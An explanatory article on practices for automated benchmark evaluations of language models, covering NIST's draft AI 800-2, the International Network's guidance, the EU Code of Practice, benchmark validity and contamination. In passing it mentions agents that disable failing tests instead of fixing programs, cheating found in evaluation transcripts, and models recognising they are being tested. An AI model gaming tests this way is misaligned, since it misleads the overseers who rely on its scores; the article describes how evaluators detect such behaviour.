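# Best practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and the case for publishing their transcripts

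## What an automated benchmark evaluation is, and who has written guidance on it

An automated benchmark evaluation is a test of a language model in which software marks the answers. The evaluator takes a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks, with a way of telling good answers from bad), gives the model each task and reports how well it did, usually as a percentage. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, writing for what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the common form, in which evaluators prompt a model with hundreds of questions and score its answers automatically. Companies that develop models, organisations that deploy them and third-party evaluators all run such tests.

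The percentage depends on many choices that a reader of the score never sees, and for a long time each evaluator made those choices alone. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The notice described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published *Best Practice*, a shorter document that builds on the draft.

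### From one item to a score

A benchmark might consist of 200 multiple-choice questions, or items, in chemistry. One item asks which of four liquids has the highest boiling point: (A) pentane, (B) diethyl ether, (C) 1-butanol or (D) butanal. The evaluator's software puts the question in a prompt, perhaps with an instruction to think it through and finish with a single letter, and sends it to the model. The model writes a few sentences about hydrogen bonds and ends with C. The grader, here a few lines of code, finds the last option letter in the response, compares it with the answer key and records a 1. It would record a 0 for a wrong answer, or for a right answer that the code cannot read, such as "butanol" with no option letter after it.

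The software then moves on to the next item. One pass through all the items under fixed settings is called a run. If the model gets 150 of the 200 items right, its score for the run is 75%.

A second run may well give a different figure, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Evaluators can lower the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but the Network points out that some variation remains even at zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. One remedy is to make several attempts at each item, but the evaluator must then decide how to combine them. Suppose the model picks the correct answer, C, in one attempt out of five. Averaging the attempts gives the item a score of 0.2. A majority vote gives 0, and a rule that counts the item as solved if any attempt succeeds (called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts) gives 1. The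 average describes what a user gets on a typical try, while pass@k is closer to what the model could do for someone who can make five tries and recognise the right answer.

The evaluation protocol consists of the items, the wording of the prompts, the model's settings, any tools, the budgets and the rules for scoring. Every score, such as 75%, is measured under one particular protocol.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen argue that open-ended questions give a much fuller picture of what a model can do but are harder to write and mark. If the question is *why* 1-butanol boils at a higher temperature than butanal, there is no letter to match. The grader is then usually a second language model, called an LLM judge, which uses a rubric that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each mark. The judge can also be wrong, so the Network advises evaluators to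 check its marks against human marks on a representative sample.

### The same test with an agent

If a model can search the web, some software has to describe the search tool to the model, run each query, return the results and start the next round. This software is called the scaffold. A model that works in a loop inside a scaffold, using tools and choosing its own next step, is called an agent. For the boiling-point item, an agent might look up the four liquids one by one and then answer C.

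The item and the grader are the same as before, but the test now mostly measures skill at looking things up instead of knowledge of chemistry. If someone has posted the benchmark's answers online, the agent may find those instead. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's evaluation centre treats internet access as a particularly consequential decision for this reason.

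Most agent items are longer than this one. In a typical item, the agent gets a faulty program and a command line inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code without affecting anything else. When the agent stops, the grader runs tests on the program and records a pass or a fail. For such items, the protocol has to specify details that hardly mattered for a chemistry quiz, such as how many steps the agent may take and how much text it may generate.

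A transcript records one attempt at one item: everything the model was shown, everything it wrote, its tool calls and their results. A log is the transcript together with the settings, software versions, timestamps, token counts (a measure of how much text the model handled) and grading. The transcript for the chemistry question might fill half a page and add little of interest to the score. The transcript for the faulty program can be very long, and only it shows whether the agent fixed the program or disabled the failing test.

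Terminology varies between documents. The Network's glossary covers transcripts and logs in a single entry, and uses "evaluation" for a benchmark and "trial" for one attempt.

### What automated benchmarks suit, and what they do not

The main advantage of automated benchmarks is that once somebody has written the items and the grader, testing another model takes computing time but little labour. Every model also faces the same questions and the same marking, which makes these benchmarks a natural choice for comparing models, or successive versions of one model. NIST recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but warns that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. According to Smith's summary of the draft, they work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when the evaluation is subjective, dynamic or has a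 person in the loop. The boiling-point question meets all three conditions because its form is fixed, anyone can check the answer, and the boiling point of 1-butanol won't change. Testing whether a model breaks bad news kindly suits an automated benchmark less well because kindness is a subjective judgement.

Automated marking can also distort what an evaluation measures, because evaluators will lean towards whatever a machine can mark, as the Network warns. They may end up measuring a proxy for what they want to know. For example, they may want to know whether a model would be useful in a chemistry laboratory, but test only whether it can answer multiple-choice questions. The Network therefore suggests using automated evaluations as a baseline or screening tool, alongside periodic human review.

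Some questions call for a different method altogether:

- **Whether safeguards hold.** Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and testing those refusals means attacking them, a practice known as red-teaming. Evaluators can automate part of it, but a fixed list of hostile prompts measures resistance to that list, and a real attacker who fails will try something else.
- **How much a model helps people.** Here the evaluator needs human subjects. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes such studies as treating the AI system's assistance as an intervention and measuring its effect, much as a medical trial does with a drug. One group might attempt a task with the model and another with only an internet search. The difference between them is the uplift. A model could do very well on the chemistry benchmark and still provide almost none, if people could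 have found the same answers without it.
- **Whether specialised work is up to professional standard.** This often takes an expert in the field to judge.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing whether language models create or amplify racial bias when they recommend houses to buyers. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, reports that people auditing the raw data by hand found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA asks NIST to recommend human review, red-teaming and field testing alongside benchmarks wherever the stakes are high. The letter doesn't give the number of missed errors, so it is evidence that the problem occurs but reveals little about how common it is. NFHA also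 raises two problems that more accurate scoring would not fix. It found that the most important decisions, about what to measure and why, come before any model is run, and that existing benchmarks were never designed to detect discriminatory steering.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) instead argues for automating more, by also using automated benchmarks to measure reliability. This includes whether an agent does the same thing twice, copes with a reworded request, or can tell when it is likely to fail. The comment draws on a study of 14 leading models and more than 500 benchmark runs, in which the researchers gave agents each task five times. An average score doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Two agents may both score 70%, but one may fail the same 30% of tasks every time while the other fails a different 30% each time. Users can plan around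 the first agent's weakness but not the second's.

The two comments are compatible. Automation depends on whether a program can check the outcome, and a program can check consistency across five attempts much more easily than it can check for an unfamiliar kind of discrimination.

### The NIST draft

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, released the first draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft is called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, but it also covers agents. NIST presents the practices as preliminary and voluntary. CAISI drew on its own work testing models with US companies. It wrote mainly for the technical staff who carry out evaluations, but hoped the draft would also help people who only read the results, such as procurement officers.

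The draft has three stages and nine practices. The table follows the descriptions by Smith and the Princeton researchers, except for the entry for practice 2.2. That entry is inferred from the Network's document, where writing evaluation code comes at the same point in a parallel sequence.

| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and choice of benchmark | 1.1 Define evaluation objectives | Stating what the evaluator wants to measure and how the results will be used |
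| | 1.2 Select benchmarks | Documenting what each benchmark measures, and whether it does so directly or by proxy |
| 2. Implementation and running | 2.1 Design the evaluation protocol | Balancing comparability, realism and cost, and getting suitable performance from the model |
| | 2.2 Write the evaluation code | Turning the protocol into software |
| | 2.3 Run the evaluation and track results | Keeping track of results over time |
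| | 2.4 Debug the evaluation | Finding common bugs |
| 3. Analysis and reporting | 3.1 Analyse the results statistically | Quantifying the uncertainty in a score |
| | 3.2 Share evaluation details and data | Giving item-level results as well as totals, and releasing transcripts |
| | 3.3 Report qualified claims | Claiming no more than the benchmark supports |

CAISI asked commenters which of the practices were established and which were still emerging, and when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. The draft treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. NIST covers the statistics of benchmark scores in more detail in a separate report, NIST AI 800-3.

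No final version had appeared by early December 2026. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that a new director of the centre was hired and fired within days in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. These problems may have contributed to the delay, although the report does not mention the draft.

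A finished 800-2 could well appear under a different number, because names have changed and the numbering of documents seems to have changed with them. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) recounts in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In August NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) still came out under the old scheme, as NIST AI 200-2. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine learning as SP 2400-102e2026. On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies, numbered SP 2400-801 and open for comment until 22 February 2027, so the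 centre is evidently still producing guidance.

### The Network's document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

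The San Diego talks also produced a list of agreed practices and open questions, which the Network published in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says this preliminary consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including the 800-2 draft. The full document followed in July, around a meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that the full document was the Network's first best practice guidance. Agreement between the 800-2 draft and the Network's document is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Network's document openly builds on the draft and the United States contributed to both.

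The Network wrote its document for third-party evaluators, including new ones, who will often be short of money and will mostly use benchmarks that other people have built. The document gives more specific advice than the draft on some points, especially elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a model shows the ability being measured. It does not explain how to build a benchmark or interpret results, and it offers only scattered advice on the draft's third stage, such as reporting a margin of uncertainty with each score. It also excludes red-teaming, uplift studies, expert assessment and tests of how a model is inclined to behave.

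Agent evaluations are also out of scope, though the Network says that many of its practices apply to them. For problems specific to agents, such as designing scaffolds and sandboxes, it refers evaluators to other work, including NIST AI 800-2, which is still a draft. AISI says the Network will give agents particular attention in its next round of guidance.

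## How established practices differ from emerging ones

In its question to commenters, NIST separated established practices from emerging ones. An established practice is one that evaluators widely accept and follow, and know how to carry out well. A practice is emerging if some evaluators recommend and use it, but its methods, adoption or benefits are still unsettled.

NIST gave no reason for the question. But it invited comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers as well as engineers, and such readers can turn a recommendation into a clause in a contract. Insurers can do something similar. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), Armilla AI and Relm Insurance already use evaluation data to price liability cover for companies that operate AI. (The Box Commons is a small body that wants independent credentials for AI agents.)

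If NIST presents an untested practice as settled, buyers' contracts may keep requiring it long after evaluators have found something better. For example, if NIST advised evaluators to set the temperature to zero so that results are repeatable, buyers might insist on it for years, even though a model's answers can still vary at that setting. If NIST instead waited for evaluators to agree, its guidance would cover topics that engineers settled long ago, such as numbering software versions, but would include very little on newer risks, such as an agent deleting a customer's database.

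### Four questions behind one label

Calling a practice established can mean that most evaluators follow it, that there is evidence it improves results, that people agree on how to do it, or that an ordinary evaluator has the resources to do it. A practice often meets some of these criteria but not others. Preregistration, for example, means agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before testing starts. The Network's glossary describes it as widely adopted across research fields and as best practice in AI evaluation. But its adoption in other fields is little evidence of how many AI evaluators do it, and in its step-by-step advice the Network only asks evaluators to define their objectives in advance.

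The table applies the four questions to four practices. According to Princeton University's comment, CAISI labels two of them as emerging in its draft: measuring worst-case behaviour (under practice 1.1) and releasing transcripts (under practice 3.2).

| Practice | Do most evaluators do it? | Is there evidence that it helps? | Is there an agreed method? | Is it affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
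| Reporting a confidence interval | Probably not yet | Yes, from statistics | Largely | Yes |
| Validating an LLM judge against people | Unclear | Yes, from cases where automated grading failed | Only in outline | Depends on who must do the marking |
| Measuring worst-case behaviour | No | Some, mostly from other industries | No | Often not |
| Releasing transcripts | No | Good for reading them, weaker for publishing them | No | Cheap to store, costlier to check |

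A confidence interval is a range around a score that shows how far chance might have moved it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by staff at Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A similar calculation for a model that got 87 right gives an interval of about 79% to 92%, so the test provides little reason to rank it above the first.

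The case for reporting a confidence interval rests on probability theory, so it doesn't need an experiment to support it. An evaluator who has kept the result for every item can calculate the interval in a few lines of code. Yet ISED still proposes that almost all evaluations include one, which suggests that many don't.

There is also some disagreement about what the interval should cover. A score could change because the model answers the same questions differently on another run, or because the evaluator picked easier or harder questions. An interval that allows for both is usually wider. Simpler methods of measuring this uncertainty are still common, but ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that NIST AI 800-3 highlights generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can measure it more precisely if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

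Good evidence also supports checking an LLM judge against human marks. ISED points out that a judge counting refusals may make systematic mistakes that push every result in the same direction. NFHA's manual audits caught invented content that automated scoring had missed, which shows that such failures occur in practice. The Princeton researchers found a related problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where errors in the answer key made agents that had confidently solved a task look overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, almost all agents scored better at predicting their own success.

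The method is less settled, and the Network doesn't specify how large the sample of human marks should be or how much agreement is enough. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of answers can easily distinguish a model that scores 40% from one that scores 80%, but it might not distinguish models that score 83% and 87%, particularly if its mistakes tend to favour one of them.

The cost depends on who has to do the marking. Almost anyone can check whether a summary mentions a date, but checking an answer about virology takes a specialist. NFHA warns that a provider can withdraw the judge model, which breaks the evaluation. The evaluator would then have to pay for marking again to validate a replacement.

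Evaluators don't even agree on what "worst-case behaviour" means. The Princeton researchers want reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database equally. Part of their argument is that engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long judged systems this way. NFHA wants NIST to define discriminatory output as a kind of worst-case behaviour in itself. The Network mentions worst-case statistics only in passing, as suitable for assessing risk. An evaluator who reported the lowest of five scores for a housing chatbot would have a worst-case statistic, but might still not know whether the chatbot steers Black buyers towards different neighbourhoods.

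Measuring the worst case can also be expensive, because the worst failures may be rare. Suppose an agent deletes a database in one of every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 74% chance of never seeing a deletion, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This practice therefore does poorly on adoption, method and cost, and guidance that covered only established practices would leave it out, even though a buyer would probably care more about a deleted database than about a few points of average accuracy.

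Reading transcripts is a more established practice than releasing them. In NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI reports using AI tools on transcripts to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations, which is good evidence for reading them. The Network tells evaluators to keep full logs and to read transcripts, especially from failed or odd attempts, but doesn't tell them to publish any. The Princeton researchers call release a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents, but their study demonstrates the value of access to transcripts, and publication is only one way to provide it.

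There is also no settled method for releasing transcripts. A transcript contains the test question, so publishing it may spoil the question for testing later models. ISED says third-party evaluators are still debating how much test data to withhold.

### What the Network leaves open

The Network does not say whether a version of an evaluation that uses less computing power counts as good practice, or which steps evaluators should prioritize when they are short of money. These are large gaps, given the document's intended readers.

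An evaluator with a 1,000-item benchmark and five attempts per item could save four fifths of the computation by cutting either the items to 200 or the attempts to one. Using fewer items would roughly double the width of the confidence interval and might drop whole topics, while a single attempt per item wouldn't show whether the model gives the same answer twice. The better choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know, so a single rule for low-compute evaluations may never be possible.

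It seems sensible to adopt the four practices in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. Saving logs, calculating intervals and reading a few dozen transcripts cost little compared with running the models, so even an evaluator with a small budget has little excuse for skipping them. Making 3,000 attempts to catch a rare failure is worth the money only if that failure would do serious harm.

Researchers also don't yet know how to measure whether a model has recognised that it is being tested if it never says so. The Network knows of no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, in which a model declines a harmless item and so appears less capable than it is, and it advises evaluators to look for them in the logs.

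### What commenters asked NIST to change

CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received. The available ones are mostly those that commenters posted themselves, and they may not be typical.

- The Princeton researchers want NIST to make reliability an objective alongside capability. They would also promote repeated runs from an optional setting to a basic requirement.
- The civil rights coalition that NFHA led wants stricter standards for high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, including results broken down by protected class and monitoring after deployment. It also asks NIST to put resources into benchmarks for those fields.
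- The Box Commons wants behavioural safety, such as whether a chatbot hands a user in crisis over to a person, to be an objective separate from capability and security. It also asks for advice on when to repeat an evaluation, and for reports that readers without technical training can use.

The coalition asks for mandatory assessment of discriminatory output, but it also reports that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect such output. If evaluators had to comply today, many would have to use tests that the coalition considers inadequate, so its request for new benchmarks is more urgent than its request for mandatory assessment. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so the assessment would be mandatory only if a regulator or a buyer adopted the requirement.

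The Box Commons raises the related problem of certification. A company testing its own model can tolerate some ambiguity, but a certifier needs a pass mark, an independent evaluator and a record of who handled the evidence. A practice that satisfies a company's engineers may therefore be too loose for certification.

### How the EU Code turns practices into commitments

The European Union has already written evaluation practices into a code with legal consequences. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply.

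The requirements for evaluations are in Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted. Companies that sign commit to evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which must have three properties:

- **Internal validity.** The results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting, and free of methodological faults that could undermine them. A company might show this with large enough samples, repeated runs or close inspection of transcripts.
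- **External validity.** The results are a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. A company might document how the test environment differs from real use.
- **Reproducibility.** The same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them. A company might point to a successful reproduction by a third party, or securely give its data and code to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

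These ways of showing validity are only examples, so each company can choose its own. Appendix 3 applies only to the full risk assessment that signatories carry out before a model goes on the market and after significant changes. Signatories also commit to lighter checks throughout a model's life, which need not meet the appendix. The Code's example of such a check is an automated evaluation. The same benchmark may therefore have to meet the appendix when a company uses it to justify a release, but not when the benchmark is a quick check during training.

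Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet their duties under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, adds that the Code also informs how the Commission judges those other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

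Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, request access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

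The Code requires more than established practices. It defines best practice as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront beyond that. Signatories commit to evaluations and elicitation that are at least state of the art. This stops companies from keeping the standard low by all doing equally little, but it also commits them to methods that may still be emerging.

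Signatories to the Code already commit to giving the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any transcript that matters to understanding a risk. If a fault affects one attempt in ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five random samples will show it. The AI Office can ask for more. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce risk.

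Because companies choose their own methods, their results are hard to compare. GovAI reports that evaluations of biological risk differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. The last claim is too strong for signatories, who commit to recording their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and to giving these records to the AI Office on request, though they don't have to publish them.

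Requiring everyone to use the same method would make comparison easier, but ISED warns that overly rigid approaches can encourage gaming or limit innovation. Martino Lena instead proposes a public taxonomy of methodological choices, which would make each company's decisions visible without requiring any particular method.

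## Choosing a benchmark that measures what the evaluator wants to know

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a language model can answer the questions its doctors ask while treating patients. A vendor offers a model that scores 92% on MedQA, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Before relying on that score, the hospital has to work out what it shows about the model's ability to answer its doctors' questions.

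### From a decision to a construct

The Network advises evaluators to begin with the purpose of an evaluation, because it affects every later choice. The hospital has to decide whether to give its doctors a model and, if so, which one. Patient data generally can't leave a hospital's control, so a clinical team may be limited to small models that run on the hospital's own computers (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026, *From Small to Large*). A ranking of the largest commercial models would then be of little use. The decision also determines which errors matter most, such as a wrong dose.

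Next, the hospital has to define its construct, the ability it wants to measure. "Giving a doctor a correct and complete answer, with sources the doctor can check, to a question typed during patient care" would be a better definition than "medical knowledge", which is too vague. The hospital should state that this definition leaves out interviewing patients and reading scans. The Network also recommends measuring the parts of a construct separately. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians judge answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. MedQA covers only accuracy.

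The hospital then needs a reason to think MedQA's items test its construct. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) provides a checklist for comparing a benchmark's assumptions with the conditions of actual use. Several assumptions behind licensing exams fail this comparison. An exam question contains all the information needed to answer it, but doctors start with only part of the information and go back and forth with the model.

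The mix of topics in medical benchmarks can also differ from that in clinical practice. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, compared MedQA with real clinical notes and found that it has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Drugs and their side effects were the most common theme in the real physicians' questions that Feng and colleagues collected.

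### Three ways for a score to mislead

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the benchmark. A score of 92% on MedQA is good evidence that a model can answer licensing-exam questions, but weaker evidence that it can help a doctor on a ward.

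The EU Code requires two kinds of validity, internal and external, which cover narrower questions than construct validity does. Internal validity concerns whether a shortcut or fault inside the test distorted the score, and external validity concerns whether the result holds outside the test. The boundaries between the three kinds aren't sharp, and the modern view in psychology, which Alaa and colleagues adopt, treats every other kind of validity as evidence for construct validity. But the three kinds of failure call for different remedies.

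BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, probably lacks construct validity. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

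The comparison is not conclusive, since bias benchmarks often disagree with one another, perhaps because "bias" covers several different things. Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. If the hospital checked MedQA against another multiple-choice benchmark, agreement between them would be less reassuring than it looked, because it could come from the shared format.

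MedQA's answer options threaten internal validity, because a model can eliminate implausible ones or recognise the right one without being able to produce it. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 12 models 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar benchmarks, first with the options and then without. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models specialised in medicine lost the most. Some of the drop is probably unfair to the models, because the researchers removed the options from every question, including one that asks for "the true statement" about a molar, which nobody could answer as intended without the statements.

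Even so, the comparison between models is useful to the hospital. Larger models led smaller ones from the same provider by 10.1 percentage points with answer options and by 13.4 without them. Multiple-choice questions therefore understate how far the small models, which the hospital is most likely to use, trail the larger ones. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes another check that keeps the options but replaces the correct one with "None of the other answers". A model that relies on spotting a familiar answer should do worse on the altered questions.

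To test MedQA's external validity, Alaa and colleagues matched each question to notes from ten real cases in which a doctor had recorded the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the cases. Llama 3 got 54% of the questions and 48% of the cases, so a hospital choosing between them by MedQA score would have picked the model that did worse on real cases. The matching was rough, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the cases, which lowered its score.

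Newer models have a similar problem. *KlinikeBench* (2026) uses 333 tasks written by clinicians, in which a model must question a virtual patient and use clinical tools. The best models reached the right diagnosis in up to 90.7% of cases but met all the criteria for success in fewer than 30% of tasks. Performance with real patients could differ again, because the patients in this test are simulated.

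### How often designers check validity

The hospital might hope that a benchmark's designers had already done this work. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, drawn from 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut the pool to 2,189, screening by a language model cut it to 522, and 29 experts chose and read the final set. For each article, the experts recorded how the designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks, scored answers and justified their claims.

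| What the designers did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

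Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, meaning the term had several competing definitions or no clear one. The designers took all their items from easily available datasets in 12.3% of articles, and some of their items in another 27.0%. Choosing items for convenience can bias a benchmark in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles harder numbers.

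These percentages are approximate, because two people who independently reviewed a sample of 46 articles agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and an article that presents evidence of validity may still describe a poor benchmark. Even so, the review has already influenced practice. The Network's advice on defining a construct follows the review's checklist almost word for word.

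### Difficulty and saturation

A benchmark that is too easy or too hard for the models being compared can't help anyone choose between them. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score about equally well. For example, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam, with no significant differences between any two. On MedQA, Nananukul and Kejriwal's top four models scored between 93.9% and 94.7%.

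Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models the evaluator is comparing. The smaller models in the same study ranged from 67.5% to 94.0% on MedQA. A hospital that can only run small models could still use MedQA to rule out the weak ones, even though MedQA no longer separates the strongest models.

Scores can also stall well below 100%, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended in February that evaluators switch to another benchmark. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected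 working code.

That is about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that always wrote working code but failed every faulty test would score about 84%, so the leading models may have had little room to improve. OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the tasks and their solutions, which could raise their scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own version of the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

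OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Evaluators should therefore inspect a new benchmark as carefully as the one it replaces.

### Item quality, number of items and cost

Medical benchmarks have doubtful items too. All 12 of Nananukul and Kejriwal's main models missed the same 107 questions out of 3,076, and on 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of independence in daily activities, is adequate on its own for judging how stroke patients fare. The keyed answer is yes, but all 12 models answered no.

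A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the answer key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions. No clinician checked those judgements, and models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. When the researchers removed these and 60 other suspect questions, the ranking of the models didn't change. Faulty questions would matter more if the hospital had set a pass mark, such as 95%. The Network advises evaluators to inspect questions by hand where they can, and the hospital could ask a few of its doctors to answer a sample before seeing the key.

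MedQA has enough questions for a fairly precise score. One leading model's 95% confidence interval was 93.3% to 95.8% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, compared with 83.6% to 91.0% on the 303 questions of MedBullets, another medical benchmark. But another thousand exam questions would only help the hospital measure exam performance more precisely.

Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $61 to run 12 models on all 3,076 multiple-choice questions. Judgements by physicians cost far more. In the study by Feng and colleagues, 149 physicians compared 1,156 pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote each answer. At the median of 127 seconds per comparison, that is about 40 hours of physicians' time.

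That study used 620 questions that physicians had actually asked, so it is much closer than MedQA to what the hospital wants to measure. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, to three general-purpose models. The results call for some caution because the company behind OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys. OpenEvidence also came first on 187 questions from an outside benchmark, though by a smaller margin.

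The hospital could use the method without relying on the ranking. It could use MedQA to eliminate weak models, preferably with the answer options removed where the question still makes sense. It could then test the remaining models on perhaps 200 questions from its own doctors, with other doctors grading the answers blind. If a model answered 85% correctly, the margin of uncertainty would be about 5 points either way. That is too wide to separate two similar models, but probably narrow enough to show whether a model is good enough to try.

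### Contamination

A model might also score high on MedQA because it memorized the answers. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's items, answers or close copies of them. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on text from the web, where popular benchmarks are widely available. Published transcripts can add to the problem, as can providers that keep the questions evaluators send them. Bean and colleagues describe a subtler form, in which developers repeatedly keep whatever changes raise the score on a popular benchmark. The model then becomes suited to that test even if it was never trained on the items.

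Anyone with the training data can search it for the benchmark's questions. Outsiders usually have to look for signs in the model's behaviour instead:

- They can give the model the first part of an item and see whether it reproduces the rest.
- They can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. In one such test, GPT-4 reproduced the missing option exactly 57% of the time on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark.
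- They can check whether the model finds the items more probable in their published order than in a shuffled one. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many providers don't offer.
- They can compare old items with new ones. GPT-4 once solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

In another probe, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only a question's answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best model managed this for 26.8% of questions and the worst for 9.3%. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

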